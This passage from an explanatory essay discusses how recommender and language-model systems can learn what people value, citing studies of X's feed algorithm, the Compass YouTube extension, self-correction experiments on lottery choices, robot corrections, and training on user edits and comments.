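In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how a ranking built on people's own behaviour can favour posts that clash with what they care about. They studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). The users filled in a questionnaire on 19 values, including tolerance and hedonism, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. In September and October 2024, a browser extension collected posts from their "Following" feeds, which show accounts they chose to follow, and their "For You" feeds, which X's algorithm selects. The researchers scored the posts for the values they expressed and compared the scores with each user's answers.

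Posts from followed accounts matched users' values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with those values. In an article that Stuff republished, three of the researchers report that the algorithm was most likely to promote posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe. It was most likely to demote posts about looking after people, being dependable, protecting nature or concern for people far away.

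Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* attributes the mismatch to people engaging more with content they disagree with. The researchers' own article explains it more narrowly. Users engaged with plenty of posts that fitted their values, mostly by liking them, but the few replies they wrote were often to posts that clashed with those values. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies made up 6.8% of interactions, but the algorithm appeared to give them far more weight than likes. Someone who argued with a post would then see more posts like it.

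The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers attribute this to Democrats objecting more strongly to the posts they reply to. Ziv Epstein also told 404 Media that there may be more right-wing content on X. The promoted values fit that possibility, since an algorithm that showed everyone more posts about tradition and security would suit Republicans better on average.

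X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies but wrote that it no longer did. He said the largest source of "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to win attention, was the part of the system that predicts replies. He also said that X had multiplied that part's weight by 15 for posts by a user's friends a month earlier, and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. The study's data were nearly two years old by then, so its measurements may not describe the current feed, but Bier's account supports the study's explanation of the cause.

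Epstein and colleagues found the clash with users' values mainly in replies rather than likes. This suggests that a company can narrow the gap using only what people do, without asking anyone about their ideals. Counting replies for less should bring the feed closer to users' values, but it is less certain how much closer it would come to what they endorse. A person who cares about protecting nature may still want to see a post in favour of a new coal mine, and may be glad afterwards to have argued with it.

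### Preferences stated during use

Members of the same team have also built tools that ask users for their values directly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let users weight each of Schwartz's values. A program estimates how strongly each post expresses each value, then ranks the feed by combining those estimates with the user's weights. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that reflected the values they wanted and differed substantially from their engagement-based feeds. *Alexandria*, by Kolluri, Su and colleagues, extends the choice to 78 values drawn from research on social media.

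People forget about controls on a separate page. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) is a browser extension that asks for preferences while people are watching YouTube Shorts, a feed of very short videos. A user types a preference, such as "scientific fun facts", and marks it "See More" or "Avoid". A language model expands the preference into a list of the kinds of video it covers. Compass then describes each upcoming video from its title, other text and three still images, and measures how closely the description resembles each preference.

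When it is unclear whether a video fits the user's list of preferences, Compass immediately asks the user and revises the list based on the answer. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass suggests an "Avoid" preference for video games. It also occasionally shows users a summary of what they have been watching, which may lead them to reconsider.

Compass removes videos that match an "Avoid" preference before the user reaches them in the feed. For "See More" preferences, it uses YouTube's own recommender. When fewer than 6% of the videos in the past 48 hours match a preference, Compass searches for suitable ones, then plays and likes them in a background tab. YouTube's ordinary engagement algorithm treats this activity as the user's own, so it learns from simulated behavior that matches the user's stated preferences. If that takes too long, Compass inserts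 matching videos directly.

Barua, Wang and Zhang tested Compass on 15 people over ten days, in up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight used the full system. The other seven used a version that adjusted the feed once when they entered a preference, and after that only when they opened a separate page and pressed a button.

With Compass, 49.3% of the videos matched a "See More" preference, compared with 20.3% in the other group. Compass users refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times each. The seven people in the other group made one refinement in total, and one of them forgot that the system existed. Compass users also felt significantly more in control of their feeds. They gave higher ratings for time well spent and purposeful scrolling, but not significantly higher, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much unwanted content they saw.

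The group was tiny, and Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive. The main measure can also rise when the feed stays the same, because a user who broadens a preference from science to history will find that more videos match it. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Compass feeds scored high from the beginning, before users had made many refinements. People mostly asked for topics, such as Beatles history or New York restaurants, and hardly ever for less time on the app. In the two-selves model, Compass tries to raise the value of the videos, but the study's fixed half-hour sessions cannot show whether people would stop sooner or later than they wished.

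### Judging a whole feed

After their 20 young adult participants had divided coins among posts, Kim and colleagues asked each to design a complete feed for one of three imaginary users: a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. Participants chose the user, said what values should guide that person's feed, then selected and ranked posts from a set of 15. The researchers had them design for somebody else to discourage answers that merely made the participant look good.

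The finished feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than randomly generated feeds did. Participants put trustworthy sources at the top. They talked most about balance and accuracy, while seven of the 20 mentioned relevance and five mentioned entertainment. Their feeds included about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement ranking, although they leaned further left. One participant put Fox News and CNN next to each other so that the reader would see more than one kind of content.

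This result seems to conflict with the echo chambers in the Twitter simulation, but participants in the two studies answered different questions. A person can reject each hostile tweet from an opponent and still want a feed that contains opposing views, which they can express only when asked about the whole feed. Kim and colleagues also deliberately chose a politically mixed set of posts, whereas the Twitter posts came from the algorithm and the accounts each user followed. People may also choose a more balanced feed for an imaginary 18-year-old than they would accept themselves. A direct test would have the same people judge the same posts both individually and as a whole feed.

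Four participants produced something close to an engagement feed. Two did so deliberately because they thought the task was to keep people on the site. The other two wanted a trustworthy, educational feed but knew too little about American news outlets to tell which were reliable. Ranking by stated preference would not have helped these two much if it had relied on their choice of posts. It might have worked better if it had used their stated aim and let someone more knowledgeable judge the sources.

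### Enjoyment, honesty and cost

People in Khambatta's experiment enjoyed the "ideal" articles half a point less on the seven-point scale. A reader could fairly ask why a recommender should trade her pleasure for her improvement. But the same people, asked after reading the article, were slightly more inclined to use the service again. The trade-off was also harsher than it needs to be because each person received only one article, whereas a feed can include both the finance tips and the scandal. Half of what Compass users saw matched none of their "See More" preferences, and they rated the system just as easy to use as the other group did.

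People may also claim worthy tastes to look good. Asking what they would "ideally" read, or whether an article on personal finance made them better off, encourages such answers. Random assignment does not remove this bias, because any group of readers may overrate a worthy article. Two other results suggest that the stated preferences are at least partly sincere. Twitter users said they did not want to hear from their political opponents, an answer unlikely to make them look good. And Compass users spent 58.7% of their watching time on the videos they had asked for, which made up only 49.3% of the feed. If they had asked for science videos only to look serious, they would probably have swiped past them.

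Most of this evidence comes from a single sitting, so it cannot show whether people would keep to a better feed for months. Their tastes might adapt to it. Khambatta and colleagues had some people read a recommended article they had declined. Those given an "ideal" pick then expressed more interest in similar articles than those given an "actual" pick (by 0.27 points). There was no such difference among people who had chosen to read their article. The researchers had not predicted this pattern and it was only borderline significant, so it justifies little more than running a longer trial. A longer trial might also find no effect. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, which found that the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over up to three months.

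For companies that depend on advertising, the most worrying result is that clicks fell from 52% to 40%, a relative loss of 23%. That drop applies only to people whose two recommendations differed. If they made up 58% of readers and nothing changed for the rest, the average loss would be about seven percentage points. It would be smaller still for ordinary news, where the recommendations should differ less often. On the other hand, people said they would pay 19% more per month, though the question was hypothetical and the starting amount was low.

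The two-selves model suggests that fewer users would quit a feed ranked this way, because they would get more out of it. None of these experiments ran long enough to measure how many users quit. A platform could find out by giving a random group of users the "ideal" ranking for a year and counting how many stayed.

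## People correcting their own choices

In the news and feed experiments, researchers compared what people did with what they said they wanted, and then had to decide which to follow. People can also resolve such a conflict themselves if someone shows it to them. The statistician Leonard Savage did this in the 1950s, after the economist Maurice Allais showed him that his answer to a question broke a rule of his own theory of rational choice. Savage changed his answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error". If other people react as he did, their corrections could be valuable training data, because each one pairs a person's original choice with what they preferred after seeing the conflict.

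Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this on 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They first explained several rules of rational choice using coloured circles, each standing for an unknown lottery that paid between $0 and $30. For each rule, participants decided whether to have the experimenters apply it for them or to make the choice themselves. For instance, if someone selected transitivity and chose A over B and B over C, they would automatically get A when the options were A and C. Any decision could determine what a participant was paid, so picking a rule carelessly could cost them money.

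Participants then made 33 lottery choices modelled on earlier experiments in which people broke the rules. Finally, a screen showed each conflict between a rule and the choices that broke it. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

| Rule | Wanted it | Broke it | Changed choices | Dropped rule | Changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: choose the same way when the same question returns | 85% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
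| Irrelevant alternatives: the favourite of three options still wins when one of the others is removed | 83% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity: A over B and B over C means A over C | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: replacing a part that two lotteries share does not change which is better | 82% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not change which is better | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
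| Dominance: choose the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |

The "broke it" column gives the share of people who wanted the rule and broke it at least once. The last three columns show how people responded to the resulting conflicts, leaving out a few cases in which they did something else, such as changing their choices in a way that still broke the rule. Across all 468 conflicts, people changed their choices in 47%, dropped the rule in 13% and changed nothing in 37%. Dominance produced 194 of the conflicts and lowers the 47% figure. Weighting the six rules equally would raise it to 57%.

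Wanting a rule did not help people follow it. Those who had picked a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not picked it, a difference that could easily be chance. So people's stated ideals did not predict their conduct here, even though they had backed them with money an hour or less before.

### One conflict in numbers

One of the independence questions used two pairs of lotteries, which participants saw at different points in the session:

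- A: $10 for certain, or B: an 80% chance of $13.50
- C: a 25% chance of $10, or D: a 20% chance of $13.50

It is tempting to take A because it is certain, and D because 20% and 25% feel much the same. But C is simply a one-in-four chance of getting A, and D is a one-in-four chance of getting B (0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20). If u is the value a person puts on an amount of money, and nothing is worth 0, then preferring A to B means that

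u($10) > 0.8 · u($13.50)

Dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 · u($10) > 0.2 · u($13.50)

which is a preference for C over D. Under the standard theory, no way of valuing money makes A and D the right choices together.

Nielsen and Rehbeck found 37 people who wanted to follow the independence rule but broke it on this question. Of these, 11 changed their choices to fit the rule, 4 dropped the rule, and 21 left the conflict unresolved. The remaining person changed a choice but still broke the rule.

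People reacted very differently to a conflict that was easier to see. One question offered a 40% chance of $6 or a 20% chance of $10, and another added a third option, a 20% chance of $7, which is plainly worse than a 20% chance of $10. Of the 18 people who wanted the rule about irrelevant alternatives but broke it here, 15 then changed their choices to fit the rule and none dropped it. The three rules that people applied least often after seeing a conflict all involve mixtures of lotteries, and Nielsen and Rehbeck cannot tell whether people disagreed with those rules or did not understand the explanation.

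### Endorsement or deference

Participants may have changed their choices because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to detect this by including the opposite of each rule, such as "A over B and B over C means C over A". About 11% of people picked these opposite rules, compared with roughly 85% for the real ones. When people's lottery choices broke an opposite rule they had picked, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 20% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 35%. So a few people will change their choices to fit even a silly rule, but this happened less than half as often as with the real rules.

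The evidence is much weaker for independence. In a follow-up with 500 people online, 75% picked the independence rule and 25% picked its opposite. People who broke the independence rule changed their choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts, the same rate as for those who broke the opposite rule. People who scored below average on a test of careful thinking changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the independence rule (36% against 17%), while those who scored above average did the two about equally often (27% and 30%). If people changed their choices because they understood the argument for the rule, one would expect the careful thinkers to side with it more. Nielsen and Rehbeck mention another possibility, that people rely on a rule when they find a choice hard. One participant told them that the choices that broke the rule had been the most troublesome to make.

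The experiment also didn't let people revise choices that broke no rule. Some people would probably have changed those too on a second look, so it is hard to know how many of the corrections came from seeing the conflict.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had tried a different method in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), using the problem on which Allais had caught Savage violating his own axiom. In Savage's version, the first choice is between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Savage initially chose the certain $500,000 in the first and the 10% chance of $2.5 million in the second.

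Savage changed his mind by imagining the gambles as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes. Tickets 1 to 11 offer the same choice in both pairs, so he should choose the same way both times. Allais thought Savage's original choices were reasonable, since a cautious person may value certainty for its own sake and have no reason to be as cautious when both options are risky.

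Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical choices of this type, then showed each of them a written argument against what they had chosen. Few were persuaded, and afterwards 17 of the 29 chose as Allais would have expected. More recently, 147 people made similar choices for real money. Of the 60 who broke Savage's rule, 32 obeyed it after reading his argument. But of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 broke it after reading Allais's. The share of the group breaking the rule was about 41% both before and after the arguments.

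So how people revise their choices can depend on which argument they read. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw a rule and an explanation of how they had broken it, but never an argument for breaking it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both types of experiment as involving some "education" or "preaching". But Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had picked the rules themselves, so they were partly taking their own advice. Their corrections look most like endorsement for the rules of consistency and irrelevant alternatives, where nearly everyone who changed anything sided with the rule. For independence, a developer who trained a model on the corrections might teach it Savage's opinion rather than the participants'.

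### How a correction becomes training data

A self-correction yields a preference pair in which the revised action ranks above the original. If someone swaps D for C in the lottery example, the pair is C over D. But the data also include the original choice of D over C. If the developer weights the two equally, the model will learn that the person is indifferent. If the developer counts the revision three times as heavily, the fitted model will give C over D a probability of 3/4. Choosing that weight assumes that second thoughts are better than first ones, which is a normative assumption of the sort Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable.

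Where someone makes a correction also helps locate the mistake. Suppose a person builds a spreadsheet in 20 steps, then undoes everything back to step 12 and tries a different approach. The mistake probably lies at or soon after step 12, and the first 11 steps were probably acceptable. A low rating for the finished spreadsheet would not have shown this. An undo can have a trivial cause, such as a slip of the finger, but what the person does next often makes the reason clear.

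Concluding that people endorse whatever they leave uncorrected is riskier. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed nothing in 37% of conflicts, even though they saw the conflict and still said they wanted the rule. Tiredness may be one reason. Participants left 31% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity for a given rule and 40% at the last, but that difference could be chance. In a version where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule, the share left alone rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last, an increase very unlikely to be chance. A system that treats every uncorrected action as approved could learn from errors that people were too tired to fix.

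### Pushing a robot

People also correct machines, for instance by pushing a robot arm away from something fragile. Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan cover this case in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, which extends the noisy-choice formula to many types of feedback. They treat feedback as a choice from a set of options, each of which stands for something the robot could do:

P(c) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

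Here c is the feedback the person gave, ψ(c) is the robot behaviour it stands for, and r is the reward the person attaches to that behaviour. The sum runs over every option c′ that the person could have chosen. For a push, the formula becomes

P(Δq) = exp(β · r(ξ + A⁻¹Δq)) / Σ exp(β · r(ξ + A⁻¹Δq′))

where ξ is the path the robot had planned and Δq is the size and direction of the push. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the push smoothly along the path, so that nearby points move a lot and distant points hardly move. The formula assumes that people tend to choose pushes that lead to a better path as a whole, which lets the robot work backwards from the push to the reward.

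Suppose an arm is carrying a cup of coffee over a laptop. The robot thinks it equally likely that its owner cares only about speed and that she also wants the coffee kept away from the laptop. With β = 1 and some invented rewards, the formula gives these probabilities:

| What she does | Reward if only speed matters | Probability | Reward if the laptop matters too | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
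| Nothing | 0 | 67% | 0 | 9% |
| Gentle push away | −1 | 24% | 2 | 67% |
| Hard push away | −2 | 9% | 1 | 24% |

If she pushes gently, the probability that she cares about the laptop rises from 50% to 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.24), or about 73%. The robot can then plan a path that avoids the laptop and use the same estimate the next time it carries a cup. Without this update, it would give way to her hand and then return to its old path.

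If she does nothing, the probability falls to 12%. The formula counts inaction as a choice like any other, so it treats her inaction as evidence that the laptop doesn't matter, even if she was just looking at her phone. A designer can reduce this problem by using a lower β for inaction or by having the robot learn only from pushes.

When a person takes over from a machine, the decision to step in suggests that the machine was doing, or was about to do, something worse than the trouble of intervening. What the person does next is also informative, because it serves as a demonstration. Jeon, Milli and Dragan similarly treat switching a robot off as a choice between letting it continue and stopping it where it is.

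In the driving experiment by Ren and colleagues, imitating the takeovers closed 15% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. Their full method, which also penalised the car's mistakes and improved on the drivers' corrections, closed 37%. A developer who only added the corrections to the training data would therefore have missed much of the benefit.

### Correcting oneself and correcting a machine

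When people revise their own work, the difference between the two versions directly measures the gap between what they did and what they later approve of. When they correct a machine, the first version is the machine's, so the difference shows where the machine fell short of what they wanted at that moment. Their corrections can also introduce their own lapses. A driver who takes over because the car is too slow may then follow the car in front too closely, as they usually do. The students in the experiment by Basu and colleagues often preferred more cautious driving than their own. They might have taken over from a timid car and driven in a way they would not have liked as passengers. Edits to machine-written text carry the same risk.

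The two types of correction also cover different situations. People step in only where the machine goes wrong, so as it improves they provide fewer corrections, and these come from increasingly unusual situations. People can correct anything they do themselves, including habits that no machine has copied yet, but only if they notice it. Most drivers in the simulator could not recognise their own driving style, so they would have had little reason to revise it.

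A person's skill limits both kinds of correction. Someone pushing a robot arm to move the cup away from the laptop may accidentally tilt the cup, and the formula above would count the tilt as part of what they wanted. Someone revising an essay can only replace a bad paragraph with one they are able to write.

### Judgements that shift between sessions

Training on revisions makes sense only if the later judgement is better than the earlier one, and sometimes it is just different. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 such choices, and six of them came up twice in every session, with the patients and their details reordered so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two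 weeks.

On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. Tossing a coin would have given a rate of about 34% to 38%, so their answers were far from random. People were least consistent when some considerations favoured one patient and some favoured the other. In one of the harder cases, the first patient was obese and had no children, while the second had a normal weight and three children but drank daily and had two convictions for violent crime.

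Keswani and colleagues then trained personal models to predict each person's choices. They divided people by how often their answers changed and by how much the pattern behind their answers changed from session to session. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable in both respects than for people stable in both. A single language model trained on everybody's answers did worse overall, and its error rate differed by five percentage points between the two groups. For the unstable group, the personal models also tended to become less accurate with time since training.

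Part of that extra error is unavoidable and does little harm. If a person's answer to the same question differs from their settled view one time in five, even a model that always predicts the settled view will be wrong one time in five. The harm comes when the model learns the stray answers or keeps following a view the person has given up.

Researchers often cannot tell these cases apart from people's choices alone. The steadier participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients over the sessions. If they had worked out what mattered to them, a model should follow their later answers, but they may instead have grown tired of reading eight facts about each patient, which would make their earlier answers the more considered ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. The participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients, and most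 of those who enrolled did not complete three valid sessions, so the figures may not apply to doctors or to less persistent volunteers.

An easier first step would be to ask consistency questions like Nielsen and Rehbeck's. They too asked people the same thing twice, then showed them both answers. When the answers conflicted, people made them match 79% of the time. Keswani and colleagues likewise suggest pointing out such inconsistencies to people whose answers keep changing. A developer who did this before training would at least know which of two conflicting answers a person kept when shown both.

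## Edits and critiques of a model's drafts

To get people to correct their own choices, researchers had to show them where those choices conflicted. Writing assistants can collect corrections without this step, because people fix a draft before they send it. Suppose Ruth asks an assistant to tell her manager, Tom, that the budget report will be late (request x). The assistant writes draft y: "Dear Tom, I hope this message finds you well. I regret to inform you that the budget report will be delayed. I apologise for any inconvenience." Ruth changes it to y′: "Hi Tom, sorry, the budget report will be late. You'll have it on Thursday." She could also leave a comment, such as "Too stiff, and it should say when he'll get the report."

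Ruth has more reason to be careful than a hired rater does, since the email goes out under her name. But she is also busy, and will probably stop editing once the email is good enough to send. Her edit shows that she preferred y′ to y at that moment, but not that she would endorse y′ on reflection.

### Three ways to learn from an edit

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of training a language model on such records. In the formulas below, π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained writes y in response to x, and π_ref is the original model, which wrote the drafts.

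The simplest way is to copy the edited versions. Training raises the average, over all the recorded edits, of

log π(y′|x)

This is imitation learning with Ruth's finished emails as the demonstrations. It fails when people only partly improve a draft, because the model also learns the flaws they leave in. If Ruth had fixed the greeting but left the grovelling apology, the model would keep writing grovelling apologies.

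Another way is to treat the edit as a preference pair, with y′ ranked above y. Misra and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the average of

log σ(β · log[π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)] − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) and β sets how strongly a given change in the probabilities counts. Before training, the two models are identical, so σ is 0.5. With β = 1, doubling the probability of Ruth's version and halving that of the draft raises σ to 0.8. The model learns the direction of her edit and can go further than she did, which helps if she stopped early.

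However, σ also reaches 0.8 if Ruth's version becomes half as likely and the draft one eighth as likely, because σ depends only on the ratio between the two changes. The lost probability may go to emails that resemble neither. DPO also needs pairs that cover the kinds of email the model might write later. With poor coverage, it may need far more edits to work well.

The remaining option is to learn from the amount of editing. The cost c of a draft is its edit distance, the smallest number of words or word fragments that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn y into y′. The developer first fits a function f that predicts this cost, by minimising the average of

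(f(x, y) − c)²

and then trains the model to write drafts with a low predicted cost, by minimising the average of

f(x, y) + β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The last term penalises the model for moving far from the original. This method can learn from drafts that nobody changed, which have an edit distance of zero. It fails when f is wrong about drafts unlike those in the records, since training will then favour drafts whose edit distance f underestimates. To guard against this, Misra and colleagues analyse a cautious version that assumes the largest edit distance consistent with the records, but they found it impractical to compute and did not test it. Edit distance is also a crude measure of what matters to Ruth, since changing Thursday to Friday counts as one word while deleting a harmless pleasantry counts as seven.

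### The assumption that edits lead to an optimum

The analysis by Misra and colleagues assumes that people's edits tend towards some best way of answering. Let q(y′|x, y) be the probability that Ruth turns y into y′, and π* the optimal model. Then they assume that

q(y′|x, y) / q(y|x, y′) = π*(y′|x) / π*(y|x)

If Ruth is nine times as likely to turn the stiff email into the short one as to do the reverse, the optimal model writes the short one nine times as often as the stiff one. A further assumption is that, whatever draft she starts from, she has a probability of at least γ of producing the single best version.

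These assumptions imply that one round of editing leaves at most 1 − γ of the emails' original distance from the optimum. If γ is 0.2, as much as 80% of the distance can remain. A model that copies the edits perfectly will keep the remaining distance, however many edits it sees. DPO has no such limit if the assumptions hold and the pairs cover a wide enough range of emails.

"Optimum" here means only the behaviour that leads to the least expected editing, with some allowance for staying close to the original model. A mistake that Ruth never notices adds nothing to the amount of editing, so the theory describes how to reach drafts that she would leave alone. When she is busy, these may include drafts she would later regret sending.

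### Choosing among the trained models

Since the best method depends on the user and the data, Misra and colleagues also trained a model on a weighted sum of the copying and preference objectives. They then let a program choose among the three resulting models during use. For each new request it picks the model with the lowest value of

average edit cost so far − α · √(log t / N)

where t is the number of the current request, N is how often that model has already had a turn, and α controls how much the program experiments. Suppose that by the 50th email, model A has written 40 drafts with an average cost of 0.34, and model B has written nine with an average of 0.45. With α = 0.5, A's value is 0.34 − 0.16 = 0.18 and B's is 0.45 − 0.33 = 0.12. The program picks B, because nine drafts are too few to rule it out. As the counts grow, the second term shrinks and the program settles on the model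 whose drafts people edit least. Computer scientists call such a procedure a bandit algorithm, after the gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them.

### Tests with simulated writers

The tasks in these experiments come from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). An assistant had to summarise documents or write emails from notes. The researchers gave the user, played by GPT-4, a different preference for each type of source. For example, reports to a superior had to be structured and respectful with a professional greeting, while emails to friends had to be informal and short with no closing. GPT-4 edited any draft that did not fit, and the assistant saw these edits but not the preferences.

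Gao and colleagues called this framework PRELUDE. After each substantial edit, their method, CIPHER, uses a language model to write a short description of the preference that would explain the edit, such as "informal, brief". When a new request arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier requests, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the assistant's instructions, without changing the model's weights. Users can read and correct these descriptions.

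Over 200 requests, the best versions of CIPHER reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. Drafts from an assistant that was told the planted preferences still needed some editing. If that amount of editing counts as full endorsement, CIPHER closed 37% of the gap between those two assistants for summaries and 78% for emails.

Misra and colleagues instead retrained a small Llama model on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, with another language model as the user. During training, the user fixed everything that clashed with the planted preference in some runs, and applied only a random selection of the preference's parts in others. In the final tests, the user always fixed everything. The table gives the average edit distance per word of the draft, so lower is better.

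| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copying edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, copying worked much better for summaries when the training edits were complete; with partial edits, it barely helped. DPO did best on emails, but on summaries with full edits it was worse than no training. Combining the objectives cut the editing of summaries by more than half but barely reduced it for emails with partial edits. The bandit was not the best in any column, but it was never far behind. Its worst shortfall, 0.159, was almost the same as the combined objective's 0.161, so these results give little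 reason to prefer one over the other.

These experiments measure how well a program recovers a preference that researchers assigned, not human reflection. The simulated users knew exactly what they wanted and never changed their minds or regretted an email. Gao and colleagues also had three people edit some of the output, but these people were following assigned preferences too. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7% when the assistant was given the preference.

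### Edits by real people

Real edits often contain things the model could not have known. In her email, Ruth promises the report on Thursday, but she didn't mention a day in her request. A model that copies many such edits may learn to invent dates.

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) found this problem in medicine. In *Actionable Feedback*, they examined 30,000 visits for which a clinician had edited a clinical note drafted by software. They estimate that in more than 45% of the notes, the clinician made at least one addition or change that the model's input did not support. Many of these edits may have been correct, since the clinician might have examined the patient or spoken to a colleague.

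The clinicians' edits are not public, so Jeong and colleagues built a substitute from public hospital records. Three small language models drafted summaries of hospital stays. A stronger model then revised each draft to match the summary a clinician had written for the same patient. Training on these revisions made the models' summaries cover more of what clinicians considered important, but also made them less accurate. One model's accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5.

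The researchers then had a language model label every edit and undo those that the patient's records did not support. Models trained on the remaining edits kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight cases, they found that the records supported the untrained model's summary better than the summary from the model trained on unfiltered edits. In nine, the model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the untrained model.

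Such a filter would delete "Thursday" from Ruth's email. That would prevent invented dates, but it would also discard the lesson that Tom needs a date. A good assistant would ask Ruth for the day or leave a blank. Neither version of the email demonstrates this, though her comment comes closer.

Edits can also go out of date. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues at Amazon (*StalePO*, 2026) tried to improve a translation model using a large collection of corrections that translators had made to the output of older systems. The new model's translations were already better in most respects, but the old corrections were still useful for style, such as replacing formal Hindi words with conversational ones. Training the model to copy the corrections raised the share of Hindi translations that passed all seven quality checks by only 1.8 percentage points. DPO lowered it by 0.4 points, which is within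 the noise.

Dhaipule and colleagues therefore used the corrections only to show the model what to avoid. Their method lowers the probability of both the old translation and its correction, but lowers that of the old translation more. It also penalises the model if its own earlier translation becomes less likely, and limits how much its choice of each word can change. The share of translations passing all checks rose by 14.9 points when judged by a language model and by 13.8 when judged by professional translators. Accuracy fell somewhat, partly because the model left more words untranslated.

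The same experiment shows how edit distance can mislead. When translations were scored by their distance from the translators' corrections, the model that copied those corrections scored best, and the model that passed the most checks scored worse than it had before training. Misra and colleagues avoid this problem by having the user edit each new draft, which a company with only old edits cannot do.

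Copying corrections makes more sense when they are better than what the model can write. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024), also on translation, got its best results by first training the model to copy the corrected translations and then training it on pairs of original and corrected versions. In *PePe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022), users of a live translation system edited its output to suit their own style. A model with separate parameters for each user did better than the alternatives on all four measures, including human judgement.

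The editor's skill matters too. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024) had professional writers edit 1,057 paragraphs written by language models to remove faults such as clichés and needless explanation. Other experts largely preferred these versions to automatic edits. A follow-up, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), trained reward models to judge writing quality and used them with a model that finds and rewrites weak passages. This moves the draft towards professional writers' preferences, which a particular user may not share.

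### Training on comments

A comment can explain an edit, and Ruth can write one without knowing how to fix the problem. The difficulty is that a language model can't copy "too stiff" as an answer to her request. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, turn comments into training data in four steps:

1. A person comments on the draft.
2. A language model reads the request, the draft and the comment, and writes several revised versions, called refinements.
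3. A language model estimates how likely it is that each refinement follows the comment, and the program keeps the one with the highest score.
4. The developer trains the original model to produce that refinement from the request alone.

For Ruth's email, the model would learn to write a friendlier message with a date or a space for one. When it answers the next request, its input would not include the stiff draft or her comment.

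The researchers tried this on summaries of Reddit posts. For each of 5,000 posts, an annotator compared two summaries, commented on the main shortcoming of a third and wrote an ideal summary. The researchers used this data to compare several kinds of training. Other people then judged the resulting summaries against ones written by humans.

| Method | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Existing instruction-following model, which wrote the drafts | 22.5% |
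| Training on its drafts | 27.3% |
| Training on human summaries | 28.9% |
| Training on refinements | 31.3% |
| Training on refinements, then choosing with a reward model | 50.8% |

The difference between the refinements and the human summaries is small enough to be due to chance. Still, the refinements did at least as well, which is surprising because evaluators generally rated the human summaries as better. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that a model learns text more easily when another model wrote it.

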